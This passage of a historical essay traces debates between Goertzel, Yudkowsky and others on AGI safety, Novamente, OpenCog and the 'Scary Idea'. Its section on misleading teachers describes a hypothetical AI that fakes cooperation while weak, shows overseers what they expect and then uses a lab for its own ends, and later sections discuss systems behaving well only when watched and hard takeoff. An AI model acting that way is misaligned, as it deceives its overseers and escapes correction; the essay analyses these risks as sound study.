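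Hibbard expected enough time for a different reason. He argued that applying intelligence well requires many fine value judgements that can only be learned from experience, and that a superintelligent machine might need more experience than a person. He therefore expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the point where intelligence rises very quickly. However, software can be copied, so only one system would have to spend that time learning.

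### Could a system mislead its teachers?

Yudkowsky raised the most serious objection on the AGI list in 2003, during a discussion of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. No known post by Wilson makes the same argument. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and therefore builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it depends on the programmer and cooperates out of self-interest. The programmer sees exactly the progress their theory predicted.

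Once the AI is more intelligent than people, it realises that cooperation no longer serves its interests. It also knows what the programmer expects to see, so nothing looks wrong until it is too late to correct. It might offer to design a much better antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with protein synthesis, then use the laboratory for its own purposes.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a system has bad goals with probability $p$, and a system with bad goals passes each lesson with probability $q$. If good systems always pass and the lessons are independent, then after $n$ passes

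$$P(\text{bad goals} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{p\,q^n}{p\,q^n + 1 - p}.$$

If $p$ is one half and $q$ is 0.9, fifty passes reduce the probability of bad goals to about 0.5%. But a selfish system that sees the advantage of cooperating passes every time, so $q$ is 1 and the probability remains one half after any number of such lessons. The teachers therefore need a test that a badly motivated system is likely to fail.

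Goertzel accepted that such a failure could happen, but said that nothing Yudkowsky had published supported even a rough estimate of its probability. He allowed that a systematic theory of AGI morality might prove necessary, but doubted that anyone knew enough to write one yet, and expected to learn more mainly by experimenting. Yudkowsky answered that without a theory, Goertzel couldn't tell whether he needed one. He admitted that his own confidence came from a large body of unpublished theory, so Goertzel had no way to check it.

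Yudkowsky and Goertzel were closer in practice than their argument suggests. Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he didn't have to halt work on Novamente, only to accept that he wasn't yet ready to create an AI beyond human level. Goertzel's early experiments were compatible with that. The following year he proposed examining the system's internals, which is the right kind of answer to the objection because it could reveal a motive that behaviour conceals, as long as the teachers can interpret what they find and the system can't yet disguise it.

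Honest early behaviour might still not predict later behaviour. A weak system may treat people well because it has never had the chance to do otherwise, and a concept of harm learned from games of fetch may not extend to medicine or politics. Goertzel conceded a version of this in 2004, when he wrote that experiments on simple systems would ultimately be "of limited value" because the Transcension, his term for a technological transformation of life and mind, would make all earlier expectations obsolete. This weakens his case considerably, since the experiments were supposed to determine whether going ahead was safe.

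### Knowing when to stop

Goertzel thought some findings should stop the builders, and gave the example of evidence that self-modifying superintelligences tend to become megalomaniacs. However, he set no threshold for stopping. His rule about mastering each stage mainly tests competence, so a system could pass every stage of reasoning and still have bad goals.

Goertzel also wanted to hurry because he feared that people would develop molecular nanotechnology or radical genetic engineering first and destroy themselves. He admitted to "a certain emotional eagerness to get on with it already". To guard against his own enthusiasm, he wanted a broad group of people to choose the guiding principles, rather than one person or a tiny research team.

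Goertzel's fallback plan was a stable AI that would police dangerous technology. It would have to be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to enormous amounts of surveillance data, so building it would be alarming if experiments had just shown that AGI goals were hard to control. Goertzel replied that keeping an AI stable is much easier when it isn't trying to improve itself. That is plausible, but stability only helps if the AI's goals are right to begin with.

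### The evidence either man had

Goertzel had learned from building Webmind and the early Novamente software, but neither was an AGI, so neither could show what happens to the goals of an AGI that rewrites itself. Even in early 2007, he placed Novamente at the infantile stage and thought a fully functional artificial infant was about a year away if the project got more funding.

Wilson's own experiments are weak evidence because he published no results that others could check. Neither man had tested an AGI, so each was asking the other to trust his judgement.

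### The 2012 version

Goertzel later made his position more detailed and more openly probabilistic. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt gave up on guaranteeing Friendliness and looked for ways to make it more likely. The two were working together on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's software. They thought a proof of Friendliness would require major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. The need for a formal definition is less of a problem for Wilson, who treated the choice of goals as a separate question, but he would still have needed a precise description of the acceptable goals.

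Three of the nine proposals relate closely to Wilson's concerns. One is to give an AGI stable top-level goals and have it derive subgoals from them, which resembles the causally clean design he wanted. But Goertzel and Pitt would let some activity arise spontaneously, and they conceded that other processes in the system might make it act against its stated goals. They suggested checking spontaneous behaviour for predicted harm to the system's other goals, a safeguard that depends on accurate predictions.

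They also proposed that the first rounds of self-improvement should be slow and closely involve people. This is a reasonable response to Wilson's worry about compounding errors, because people could correct a mistake before the next rewrite built on it. They recognised that the AGI would need a strong built-in motivation to consult others about its modifications, but that motivation is itself a goal that would have to survive those modifications.

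Goertzel and Pitt's third proposal was to advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, slowly enough to revise both at each stage. To allow this, they recommended starting serious development soon, while slow computers and programming tools would still limit its pace. Wilson also feared what careless builders could do with cheap computing power. But early work, especially open-source work, also gives those builders better designs to run on faster machines. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that malicious groups might copy an open project. They still favoured openness, partly because more people could find the project's flaws, but said that no one could weigh the risks rigorously.

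The earlier debate had already exposed weaknesses in some of the other proposals. A community of AGIs might restrain a member that went wrong, but Goertzel and Pitt concede that this offers no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics change. The teaching plan would initially bias OpenCog towards seeking its teacher's approval, which would give it a reason to behave well when the teacher is watching. This is a mild form of the problem Yudkowsky described. Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to explain their judgements as well as reward and reproach the system, which might help it learn the reasons for those judgements.

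Their own experiments were still at an early stage. OpenCog's virtual characters had simulated needs such as energy, certainty and company. The researchers were studying how these needs interacted and affected behaviour, and had not chosen them for the purpose of promoting Friendliness. They wrote that no one had ever experimented with the process of an AI repeatedly making itself more intelligent.

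## What later events and later AI systems show

### The institute funds Novamente's successor

In January 2005, eight months before Wilson's twelve-point reply to Goertzel, Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". He added that if he didn't believe this, he would be working for Goertzel already. Three years later, Yudkowsky's institute helped pay for an AGI project built on Novamente's code, and Goertzel was the institute's director of research.

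Wei Dai, a computer engineer who followed these debates closely, found this baffling. He quoted the 2005 remark in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Advice for AI makers* (2010) on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's discussion site. He asked how the two men had resolved their argument. Nobody at the institute had answered when he asked before, so he suspected a power struggle that had ended in a secret compromise.

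Goertzel's account is more mundane. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), he wrote that the institute and Novamente LLC jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog in 2008. He took the title of Director of Research while the institute was helping to fund the project, but never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship weakened after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. Once the institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. (The profile published with his October 2007 interview already lists the title, so either the appointment came before the money or somebody updated the profile later.)

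Yudkowsky's short answer to Dai in the LessWrong thread was that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". Another reader asked how much of this harmlessness was perceived impotence and how much was a sane way of thinking. Yudkowsky replied, "Wholly perceived impotence." This is Yudkowsky's account, so it gives Goertzel's view only secondhand.

The 2005 and 2010 remarks are consistent, because the risk from Novamente depends on two probabilities:

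$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{Novamente becomes an AGI}) \times P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{it does}).$$

In 2005 Yudkowsky put the second probability close to one. By 2010 he had stopped worrying about Goertzel because he expected him to fail. He said then that the first probability was very small, and nothing in his answer suggests that he had changed his mind about the second.

OpenCog's resources gave him some reason to think so. In October 2010, Goertzel (2010) expected funds for a handful of full-time staff for two years. He also had some graduate students at Xiamen University applying OpenCog to robots, and Novamente LLC was paying for a small amount of work. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would still be an enormous risk, and Dai kept pressing. He asked about other AGI builders who might find funding because of Goertzel's post. Yudkowsky said, without explaining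 why, that the post seemed far more likely to have the opposite effect.

The institute may also have wanted Goertzel's credentials. In a passage quoted in the same thread, someone apparently at the institute complains that its efforts to look more credible never changed anything. The examples include writing code, which led to OpenCog, and making "Professor Ben Goertzel" director of research because Yudkowsky had no academic credentials.

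Yudkowsky did not soften his position in his other writing from the year of the OpenCog grant. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he described realising in late 2002 that his own early AI designs would have been fatal if they had worked. He had once argued, much as Goertzel did, that going ahead without full knowledge was a reasonable risk. He now thought that the only safe policy for someone so ignorant was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe. He wrote that even the most careful project in the field might not be careful enough.

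### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his October 2010 essay after many readers sympathetic to the institute commented on one of his posts about OpenCog, telling him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. He called this view the Scary Idea and defined it as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Wilson's position in 2005 was milder, since he would have gone ahead with the best probabilistic methods if verification turned out to be impossible.

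Goertzel said that he had never seen a clear argument for the idea, so he assembled one from what people around the institute had told him. It has four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon diverge from them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
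- A hard takeoff from any design that isn't provably Friendly will very likely produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He agreed much less with the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have already changed a great deal and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would turn out, which he thought would depend on features of the AGI that researchers still had to identify, partly by experimenting on early systems.

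His point about fragile values is the weakest of these. He had in mind only variety among people, who share the same kind of brain, and that is little evidence about a machine that gets human values slightly wrong. Some readers also thought he had misstated the worry. They thought the main difficulty was putting human values into a machine correctly initially, and that drift was secondary.

The point about takeoff matters most. Goertzel proposed to build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their cognition, and form a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide collectively whether to go further. This plan is safe only if the early systems can't take off by themselves. Goertzel expected that they couldn't, but he gave no argument that would show this for a particular design.

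Goertzel was more convincing when he said that showing a disaster to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. Suppose a hard takeoff has a 70% chance of happening, and a takeoff from an unproven design has a 70% chance of ending badly. The combined risk is 49%, which falls short of "highly likely" but is still too high for any sane person to start the project. Goertzel could therefore refute the Scary Idea as he had defined it and still be far from justifying his own plan.

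### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was feasible, though his objections vary in quality. He pointed out that a proof about a physical computer depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, but such revisions seldom stop ordinary computers from following their programs. He also pointed out that no proof can rule out hostile aliens who are waiting for humanity to become intelligent enough to eat. Wilson, however, had asked only for the system's goals to stay within bounds, which has nothing to do with aliens.

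The objection that nobody can turn "Friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal is much better, and it applies even to Wilson's narrower proof. Goertzel thought that people understand their own values largely through experience and empathy, and that an AGI would best acquire them by interacting with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee.

Computing power was the other serious obstacle. Goertzel believed his GOLEM design was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but far too wasteful of computing power to build. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would have to be unpredictable to some degree. Wilson had been working on this question of tractability in 2005, and five years later Goertzel had still seen nothing from the institute's researchers to change his mind.

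The economist Robin Hanson, whom Goertzel had listed among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea, replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He was sceptical that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If one could, he saw only a remote chance that a provably friendly design would let its makers constrain it much, and an even smaller chance that a small, secretive team would produce that design. But he thought it pretty likely that growth in the world economy would speed up suddenly and that most future intelligence would be machine-based. He expected competition to then produce creatures whose values differ from ours. In that sense he expected a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI, and he saw little point in trying to prevent it anytime soon, because the attempt might require a world government. Hanson therefore shared Goertzel's doubts about the institute's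 remedy, but he gave no support to the hope that good teaching would keep machine values close to human ones.

A commenter on Hanson's post argued that a pocket calculator already keeps its goal separate from its problem-solving, and that nothing prevents someone from scaling up the problem-solving while leaving the goal arbitrary. Goertzel returned to this question in a 2012 exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he accepted that separating goals from methods was useful and said he did so in his own work. Still, he felt that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel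 said he was not persuaded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Muehlhauser has the stronger logical argument, but the thesis concerns which minds are possible and doesn't settle which ones a given way of building and teaching AI will tend to produce.

In the dialogue, Goertzel also made an argument that bears directly on Wilson's demand for consistent probabilistic reasoning "from the ground up". Proofs that probability theory is the correct way to reason under uncertainty assume, among other things, that every route to a conclusion must give the same estimate. Goertzel objected that only a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could satisfy this assumption.

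Novamente's fetch lesson can illustrate the difficulty. The system used facts about size and weight to infer a 0.74 probability that it could carry the ball. Suppose it also knew that balls are toys and that it could carry 90% of toys. An ideal reasoner would combine everything it knew and reach one answer, but a system short of time might settle on 0.74 or 0.9, depending on which facts it examined first.

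Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that science works because it approximates the ideal better than faith or tradition does. This is a reasonable defence of probability theory, but Wilson needed more. Proving that a system's goals stay within bounds requires knowing how far its approximations can stray from the ideal, and in which direction.

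### Neural networks instead of either design

Neither Novamente nor a verified Friendly AI became an AGI. The powerful AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Developers train them by repeatedly measuring their errors on enormous amounts of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce those errors. Further training rewards the behaviour the developers want. Nobody writes the system's goals into a node, as Goertzel would have done, or proves anything about those goals beforehand.

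In a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, predicted that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A team that insisted on solving Friendliness before building AGI would therefore probably lose the race. He also thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that the outcome would be good. Legg was right about the order, since developers now have very capable systems but only imperfect methods of aligning them. The reply is still a fair answer to anyone who argues for joining the race in order to win it.

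Later events also support Wilson's fear that cheap computing power would let builders create AI without understanding it. Neural network training isn't a genetic algorithm, but it also finds working systems by search, and two networks with different aims can get identical scores. However, Wilson expected a failed AGI project to end everything almost at once. Developers have so far released successive generations of models, found faults in them and trained the next. This is closer to the gradual path Goertzel expected, though it doesn't show that the path will stay gradual.

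Experience with neural networks doesn't test Novamente itself either. Goertzel planned to check his lessons by inspecting the system's internals, and Novamente stored much of its knowledge as links that an engineer could read. The same check is much harder on a neural network, because its knowledge is spread across billions of unlabelled numbers. Trouble with a neural network therefore doesn't show that his method would have failed on Novamente. Novamente would also have learned and generalised by different means, so success with a neural network wouldn't show that the method would have worked.

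Yudkowsky no longer presents verification as something his institute might finish in time. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Stellar Moments' unsigned summary of a January 2026 debate, he maintained that a "black-box" superintelligence would kill everyone. If "black-box" is his wording, he still objects to building a mind that its makers don't understand. In the same debate Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist, thought that approximate safety through layers of defence might be enough, a position fairly close to the hybrid approach that Wilson had ranked second to proof. In his 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel still treated the stability of an AGI's goals as a design problem.
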